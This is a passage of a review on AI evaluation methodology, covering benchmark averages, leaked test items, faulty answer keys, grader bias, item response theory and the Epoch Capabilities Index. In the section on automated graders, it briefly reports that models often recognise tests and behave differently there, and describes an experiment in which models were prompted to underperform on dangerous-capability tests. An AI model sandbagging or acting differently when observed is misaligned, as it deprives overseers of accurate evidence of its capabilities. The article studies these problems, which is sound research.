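| System B | 80% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 40% | 62% |

Both systems would score 62 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of problems at each length. A is reliable on problems of up to four steps but fails most of the longer ones, while B makes mistakes even on the easiest problems but its accuracy falls slowly as problems get longer. With only the three shorter lengths, A would lead by 93 per cent to 73, and with only the two longer ones, B would lead by 45 per cent to 15.5. The average therefore depends on the mix of problem lengths the benchmark's designer chose.

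Voudouris and colleagues accept that an evaluator may want to summarise the curve, for example by the largest number of steps at which the system has a high chance of success. This number has a clearer meaning than an average, but it doesn't always show which system is better, because the ranking can depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 90 per cent, A manages four steps and B manages none, but at 40 per cent, A still manages four and B manages 16.

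Unlike an average of 62 per cent, a curve can also support testable predictions about harder problems. If a system gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve 0.98⁸, or 85 per cent, of eight-step problems and 0.98³², or 52 per cent, of 32-step problems. An evaluator who has tested only the shorter problems can predict the result for the longer ones and then check it. If the system solves 20 per cent of the longer ones, the assumption of independent errors is wrong, and perhaps the system loses track of earlier results.

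Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with relying on the average by imagining someone who measures the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. The person dips eight things into the tea, including glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, which gives a temperature of 62.5 per cent. This figure rises with the real temperature, but it also depends on which objects were available. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5 per cent on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, has the same weakness.

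The comparison may even make benchmarks look better than they are. Anything that reacts to a cool cup of tea should also react to a hotter one, so the count would at least put several cups in order of temperature. Systems A and B can't be ordered this way, because each does better than the other on some of the problems.

### What this approach requires

An evaluator first has to say which system the measurement describes. A model on its own, the same model with a search tool, and a product that filters the model's answers can have different capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered product to a fragile glass in a protective box, where the glass is still fragile and a hard enough shake could break it.

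The evaluator must then define the task's demands without looking at the system's results. If "hard" just means "often answered wrongly", explaining wrong answers by the difficulty of the questions is circular. The same objection has been raised against many latent-variable models, which estimate difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures.

Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes most tasks hard for language models. They argue that early scientists improved thermometers despite mistaken theories of heat, because those scientists stated their assumptions and could correct them. But arithmetic is an unusually easy case, and it is much less clear what an evaluator should count to measure the difficulty of writing a legal argument. The paper also doesn't report measurements of any real system.

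The approach is most attractive for dangerous capabilities, which evaluators can't always test directly. They could vary the demands of harmless tasks that resemble a dangerous one and extrapolate, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This works only if the same demands determine success on both kinds of task, which would be hard to confirm because it might require the test evaluators want to avoid.

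### Does every score need a theory?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, ask for less. They argue that every score already assumes some theory of capability and that evaluators should state which one. Averaging right answers, for instance, relies on what psychologists call classical test theory:

φ = θ + ε

The observed score φ equals the true score θ plus a random error ε, which averages out to zero. All questions count as equally informative. (Here θ is a single number, whereas for Voudouris and colleagues it stands for all the relevant properties of the system.)

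Another theory divides capability into separate skills. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so a system that lacks either skill will get it right only by guessing or by some shortcut. A system with both skills may still get it wrong. Under this theory, the evaluator reports which skills a system has mastered, and two systems with the same average score may have mastered quite different skills.

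Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven openly available models on eight tasks. The average and a latent-variable model mostly ranked the seven models in the same order, but two theories based on skills gave different scores for social reasoning from the same answers. Under one, poor film recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. Under the other, they could also mean a lack of general knowledge, and the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

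Jo and Wilson don't consider any of these theories correct in general. Voudouris and colleagues are stricter and wouldn't call the average a measurement of capability. One objection to both positions is that some developers just want a quick way to compare two versions of a product. Jo and Wilson accept this use but point out that people later quote the same scores as evidence of scientific progress or safety. A rough average may be good enough for choosing a coding assistant for familiar work, but it gives a regulator much weaker evidence of what a model could do on tasks outside the test.

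### How a benchmark turns a capability into a score

The designer of a benchmark defines a capability, selects tasks, chooses an answer format and a scoring rule, and makes a claim about what the scores mean. Bean and colleagues examined all of these steps in their review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445.

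| Choice | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% of papers defined what they measured; 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Selection of tasks | 12.3% used only readily available datasets and another 27.0% used them in part; 17.1% chose at least some tasks at random |
| Answer format | 46.4% used free responses, 40.0% multiple choice, 38.5% short answers and 21.1% structured formats, with some overlap |
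| Scoring | 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% an AI grader and 13.0% human ratings, with some overlap; 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Claim | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity; 32.4% compared models with people and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting |

These figures are approximate because many of the questions required judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

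The 47.8 per cent is a share of the definitions, not of all the papers. Only about 41 per cent of the papers gave a widely agreed definition, while 37 per cent gave a contested one and 22 per cent gave none. A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake, since even careful work wouldn't produce an agreed definition of "harmlessness". Stating a definition at least lets readers see which version of the concept the benchmark covers.

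Selecting tasks for convenience can leave out the demands that matter most. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the scores wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

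The lack of statistical tests makes small differences hard to interpret. If one model scores 80 per cent and another 82 per cent on 500 randomly chosen questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the second model's lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question may reduce the uncertainty.

Claims based on a benchmark can go beyond what it tests, as with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators presented it as a way to study informal reasoning and said its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but they would want a clearer explanation before anyone used the scores as evidence of logical reasoning more broadly.

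A more modest claim is that benchmarks rank systems correctly even if the scores mean little. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites good evidence for this from image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking didn't. However, this stability depends on the models having the same training data. Language model developers use different data, some of which may include the test.

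### Leaked test items

Benchmark questions and answers often circulate on the internet, where developers collect training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct way to look for them in base models, models that developers have not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. One model reproduced the typo "examble" from a programming problem.

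They tested four models on 20 benchmarks and recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had reproduced 96.3 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85.4 per cent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark.

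The adjusted scores aren't estimates of capability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's adjusted score on OpenBookQA was 14.2 per cent, but only 14.6 per cent of the questions could still earn credit, so it answered about 97 per cent of those correctly. The data don't show whether ERNIE is good at such questions or had also memorised many that this strict method didn't detect.

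Another way to check whether scores depend on familiarity with the tasks is to change the tasks. The same researchers repeated an earlier experiment with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

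Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to have learned rules used in hidden tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks also contain vocal ranges, so this case alone is weak evidence. But Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

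### Wording and answer format

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even if the meaning stays the same, as it often did on the questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators shouldn't treat such changes as random noise. They add a term to the classical formula for each question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording xᵢ. It would average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, but most benchmarks use only one wording per question. The same people usually write all the questions, so their style can favour one model across the whole benchmark. If this adds five points to a model's score, writing another 10,000 questions in the same style won't remove those points.

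Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking each question in several ways. They still have to decide which rewordings to include, and nobody knows how often real users would choose each one.

Answer format can matter as much as question wording. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about tendencies such as giving unrequested warnings. Some items were statements to agree or disagree with, and others were scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats were meant to cover the same tendencies, but the average correlation between their scores was −0.067, so a model's score on one was almost no help in predicting its score on the other. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so unreliable scores may partly explain the low correlation.

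Contreras studied how models describe themselves, and tests of ability may be less sensitive to format. Bean and colleagues still recommend separately measuring a model's ability to follow the required format, and letting it retry if it gets the format wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden automated tests determine whether the new code passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

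Of the audited tasks, 59.4 per cent had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered extra functions that the model had no reason to write, and a further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

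The auditors chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the fault rate across the whole benchmark is lower. Even so, they found faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks they audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of all 500. A model that fixed every bug but couldn't guess the missing requirements would score about 84 per cent. The best result at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for real improvement.

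Leaks can hide this kind of fault. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't. That information apparently came from the software's release notes. A wrong answer key lowers the scores of models that weren't trained on the answers, and a leak raises the scores of models that were, so together they can make a difference in memory look like a difference in programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

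### Errors by automated graders

Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators often use a language model to grade the responses. These graders can favour irrelevant features. In Contreras's study, people and AI graders both rated how verbose 25 models were. The AI graders' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. The human raters were apparently responding to something besides length, such as needless disclaimers.

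Comparing a grader's decisions with those of people or other graders can expose such problems, but simple percentages of agreement are misleading. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of answers at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Of these papers, 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so they may not be typical.

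Fixed scoring rules can fail as well. Caban cites research in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in one benchmark. A score of 40 per cent on those tasks would be barely better than doing nothing.

Some agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. In another study that Caban cites, changing the simulated customer altered agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than of Standard American English, so an error in measuring capability can hide unfairness.

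Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the grading. If they keep 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the "valid signal", at most 42 per cent of it remains. This is a useful warning that faults accumulate, but the calculation treats validity as a quantity with a true zero and assumes that the losses are independent. Caban calls it a heuristic, and couldn't quantify the validity of the grading for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the study.

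Even an accurate grader can assess only what the model does in the test. The models of 2026 often recognise tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. They might also hide abilities. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critiques, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones.

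### Why human tests may not transfer

Developers often give models tests designed for people, including university entrance exams, professional exams and personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population. To use it for another, they should check for *measurement invariance*, which means that the test relates to the construct in the same way in both populations. In symbols,

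F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score on an item, ξ is the latent trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A law exam breaks this condition if a model has memorised the questions and so scores higher than a person with equal legal skill.

To test invariance, researchers often use a simple model of each answer:

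X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is a constant, ε is noise and λ is the item's *loading*, which measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Sühr and colleagues studied a personality item about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, and squaring this shows that the trait explained 36 per cent of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6 per cent. The item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, 0.24.

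This comparison has an important weakness, because the 470 people really differed in open-mindedness, whereas the 100 runs came from one model and may have differed only by chance. An item could distinguish well between models and still have a low loading across repeated runs of the same model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is open to dispute.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) avoid this weakness in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* by comparing 56 models. They gave the models tests of personality and attitudes to risk, and estimated how much of the variation came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question. This bias accounted for 81–90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9–16 per cent in people.

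A model with such a bias can appear to have an ordinary human personality. Questionnaires often reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, the reversed items count as 2. If half the items are reversed, its average is 3. In one large human sample, average scores for five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a score of 3 would seem ordinary.

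Tests of ability have right answers, which makes this bias less of a problem. But people also use exam results to infer skills that the exam doesn't cover. A person who passes a law exam probably knows not to invent court cases, while a language model may pass and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge penalised for citing fake cases generated by AI.

Invariance can fail between models too. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. A ten-point gain in law therefore raises a model's average almost six times as much as a ten-point gain in chemistry. If a developer trains a model specifically on law, the model's score will rise much more than any general ability the test is supposed to measure.

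### Could researchers recalibrate the tests?

These failures don't rule out adapting human tests for AI. Psychologists already adapt tests for new countries and age groups by replacing items that don't work and re-estimating the loadings. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists. They can give a model the same test thousands of times without it remembering the previous attempt, change one feature of a question at a time, and train several models on the same material before comparing them.

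Anyone calibrating a test for AI models would first have to decide which population of models to use. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. A sample of 100 variants would contain much less information than a sample of 100 unrelated people. New models also appear so quickly that a calibration might soon be out of date.

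Contreras wrote a new questionnaire instead of adapting a human one. It covered behaviour typical of AI systems, such as refusing too many requests or giving unrequested warnings. Each of the 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks, as the answers formed five consistent factors and the items within each factor agreed closely (reliability of at least 0.93 out of 1).

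The study then compared the answers with what the models did in open-ended conversations. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the responses, and the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain this, because they would still have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though its margin of error included zero.

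An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against AI graders might have wrongly concluded that it worked. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' own answers correlated at 0.53 with the AI graders' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings.

Recalibration is more promising for tests of ability, because a model that solves an equation is showing the behaviour of interest, rather than only describing it, as a model does when it says it is cautious. Researchers could write new questions to prevent leaks, vary the demands they think make the questions hard, and drop questions that a model can answer without the intended skill. They would then have evidence about how the test works for AI, instead of assuming it works as it does for people.

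## Inferring capability from many test scores

A benchmark score depends on both the system's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Given results for many systems on many questions, a statistical model can estimate the two separately. Psychologists developed a family of such models, called *item response theory*, for human exams. AI researchers now use these models to compare systems evaluated on different tests.

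### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest of these models takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Its data are a table with a row for each system and a column for each question, in which 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each system gets one number, its ability θ, and each question gets one number, its difficulty b. The probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

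P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The S-shaped curve σ is the *link function*, which converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. A system has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Its chance is 73 per cent if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent if two units above, and 27 per cent if one unit below.

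A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose where to set zero.

The Rasch model lets an evaluator compare two questions without knowing how able the systems are. Take only the systems that got exactly one of the two questions right. For each of them, the odds that it was the first question are

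e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁)

The ability θ cancels out. If 220 systems got only the first question right and 80 got only the second, the odds are 220/80 = 2.75. The natural logarithm of 2.75 is about 1, so the second question is about one unit harder. If the model is correct, weak and strong systems would give the same estimate of this difference.

The Rasch estimate of ability uses only the number of right answers. Two systems that each get seven of the same ten questions right receive the same estimate, whichever seven they were.

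### Questions that carry more weight

Some questions separate strong systems from weak ones better than others do. The *two-parameter model* adds a number for this, the question's discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose a system's ability rises from half a unit below a question's difficulty to half a unit above it. Its chance of answering correctly rises from 27 to 73 per cent if a is 2, but only from 44 to 56 per cent if a is 0.5.

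Each right answer now counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Suppose three questions have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. A system that gets only the third right has a weighted total of 2, so it receives a higher ability estimate than a system that gets only the first two right, whose total is 1.5. The weights are estimated from the data and don't reflect the evaluator's view of what matters. A question that strong systems miss more often than weak ones gets a negative discrimination, which may mean its answer key is wrong.

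The drawback of this extra flexibility is that the order of difficulty can differ between systems when discriminations are unequal, whereas in the Rasch model it is the same for every system. For example, suppose one question has b = 0 and a = 2, and another has b = 0.5 and a = 0.5. A system with an ability of 2 has a 98 per cent chance of answering the first correctly and a 68 per cent chance on the second. For a system with an ability of −1, the chances are 12 and 32 per cent, so the first question is the harder one for that system.

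Multiple-choice tests need a further number for lucky guesses. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the three-parameter version:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

With five answer options, c is 0.2, so even a very weak system gets a fifth of its answers right. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly.

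All three models assume that one ability is enough to explain the answers, so among systems with the same ability, success on one question should be unrelated to success on another. Leaked benchmark questions break this assumption, because a system that has memorised one question has probably memorised others.

### What a dominant factor shows

*Factor analysis* works with scores on whole tests and allows for several abilities at once:

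x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a system's test scores, f is a shorter list of its latent abilities (the factors), and e contains the errors specific to each test. L contains each test's loadings on the factors. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.48. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

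Researchers who apply this method to language models usually find that nearly all the tests correlate positively. Kearns describes two such studies. Burnell and co-authors (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They identified three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, though these fit the data poorly by the usual standards. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found that one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores. They called it "artificial general ability", after the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

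A dominant factor supports the claim that one number summarises much of the difference between the systems in the sample, but it doesn't show that they have a single underlying ability. Suppose one test needs skills A and B, a second needs B and C, and a third needs A and C, and the three skills are unrelated. If the skills vary equally and each test score is the sum of its two skills, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. One general factor with loadings of 0.71 would fit these correlations perfectly, although no skill is common to all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916.

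The size of the general factor also depends on which models are tested. A sample that mixes tiny models with the largest ones will have a strong general factor because the large models score higher on almost every test. Among models of similar overall strength, their specialities explain more of the differences in scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a single factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method, which applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

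score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, and shallow if their difficulty varies widely.

The formula can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 1, and model X scores 88 per cent on the first and 27 per cent on the second. X is about 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is 3 units harder. Model Y took only the second benchmark and scored 73 per cent, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above the first's. Y is therefore 2 units more capable than X and should score about 98 per cent on the first benchmark.

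Real scores don't agree this neatly, so a computer looks for the values of C, D and slope that give the smallest total squared error. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models do little to connect one benchmark to another. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope would produce the same predictions, so they also had to fix the unit and the zero, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

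On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues got about as good a fit by replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, so the data don't determine the shape of the link function or whether the units are equal.

One way to test such an index is to predict scores that weren't used to fit it. Ho and colleagues held back a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This result is useful, but the test was fairly easy because other scores for the same models and benchmarks usually remained in the data. Predicting results on a new benchmark would be harder, since its difficulty and slope would be unknown.

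Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers have different priorities, and accept that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities.

They also checked whether developers were tuning models to the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on recent benchmarks that at least one leading laboratory had reported than on the others. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

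Using whole benchmarks instead of individual questions makes the data easier to collect, but it also means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without adding any questions. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also very uncertain and probably overestimated, because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

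### The index in 2026

The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
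| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to 145, while WeirdML can tell models apart over a wider range.

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. The index reports a 90 per cent interval for every AI model except the two that define the scale. To qualify, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common range.

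The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so it changes them to 0.1 and 99.9. Tim H (2026) objects to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The Bayesian fit depends on the logarithm of a score's odds, which is 4.6 at 99 per cent, 6.9 at 99.9 and 9.2 at 99.99. The choice between these cut-offs is arbitrary, yet it can change the estimate for a model with a perfect score. The older least-squares method would have treated all three scores as practically the same.

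Epoch AI also publishes separate figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and estimates capability again from the scores in that field alone. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows how much this can matter:

| | General | Software engineering |
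|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A software company that chose by the general index would pick the model that did worse on programming. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the separate figures for each field can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

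### Is the general factor just model size?

Language models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better on most tasks. Human test-takers have no equivalent that a researcher can look up. Factor analysis looks for whatever makes scores rise and fall together, so Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in the models' scores largely reflected their size.

Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The proposed *structured capabilities model* has two steps:

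f = w log n + u

x = Lf + e

In the first equation, n is the number of parameters, w measures how strongly each capability rises with size, and u is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. The second equation is ordinary factor analysis. Kearns also converted the scores to log odds, with an allowance for guessing, because performance tends to follow an S-curve as models grow.

The table compares three of the versions Kearns fitted, each with five factors. It gives the largest factors' shares of the variance the tasks have in common.

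| Scores | Size included? | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Log odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the general factor in the first row is an illusion created by size. But in the second row, the dominant factor also breaks up when the scores are converted to log odds and size is left out. The change of scale therefore explains the break-up better than the information about size does. The factors can also correlate, and those correlations could still reflect a general tendency to do well.

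Other results in the thesis suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance along the main dimension fell by a fifth. Something else was also making the same models do well on many tasks, possibly the quantity or quality of their training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture.

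The measures of fit favoured different models. Among the models that used log odds, the one without size reproduced the correlations slightly better, scoring 0.984 against 0.978 on an index where 1 is perfect. The structured model, with size included, did better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better). This shows that size helps to explain the scores, but not that the remaining factors are real capabilities.

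Kearns also tested how well capability estimates predict scores on an unseen task, holding out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns learned how those capabilities related to scores on the held-out task from the models in the bottom 80 per cent on that task, then predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
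|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Principal component analysis also reduces many scores to a few dimensions, but it has no term for errors specific to one test. The structured model beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks. That is weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least that often about 18 per cent of the time. One task, working out when events happened, accounted for 70 per cent of the total difference in error. Kearns reports that the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

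The clearest result is that scores on other tasks predicted performance much better than the number of parameters alone did, so the estimated capabilities must reflect something besides size. The predictions were still rough. Their average squared error of 1.156 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.1 in log odds, roughly the difference between 50 and 75 per cent.

### Rating the demands of each question

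All of these methods estimate how hard a question or benchmark is from how often systems fail it. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular. If a faulty grader rejected half of the correct answers on a benchmark, the Epoch formula could assign the benchmark a higher difficulty, and the scores alone wouldn't show that the tasks were no harder.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, add that the estimates depend on the particular systems and benchmarks in the data. They instead rate what each question requires before looking at any system's answers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with descriptions and examples for levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above:

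- Eleven cover cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think.
- Five cover branches of knowledge.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how much material it contains.

For example, a question about a girl who looks for her marble in the wrong place, because someone moved it while she was away, might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question with ten easy additions, all of which must be right, would be rated higher than a single easy addition for the amount of material, but not for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating from 0 to 100 records how hard the answer is to guess.

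A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared a language model's ratings with people's to check that the rubrics were clear. They then tested 15 language models on the questions.

The evaluator plots a system's success rate against the level of one demand and defines the system's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If a system succeeds on 90 per cent of questions at level 2 of logical reasoning, 70 per cent at level 3 and 30 per cent at level 4, its ability in logical reasoning is about 3.5. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives an *ability profile*. Adding another system to the study wouldn't change the profile, but it could change every estimate in the Epoch index.

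An ability profile can help explain why a system fails a particular question. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, even though its third ability is far higher than the question requires. A model with a single ability could hide the weakness in one area behind the strength in another.

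In these profiles, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning, and on understanding other people. If size raises some abilities more than others, a general factor that correlates with size will describe knowledge better than reasoning.

Applying the rubrics to the benchmarks showed that many of the benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. Some have too few questions at certain levels of the relevant demand, and some require abilities that they weren't supposed to test.

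### Predicting success on individual questions

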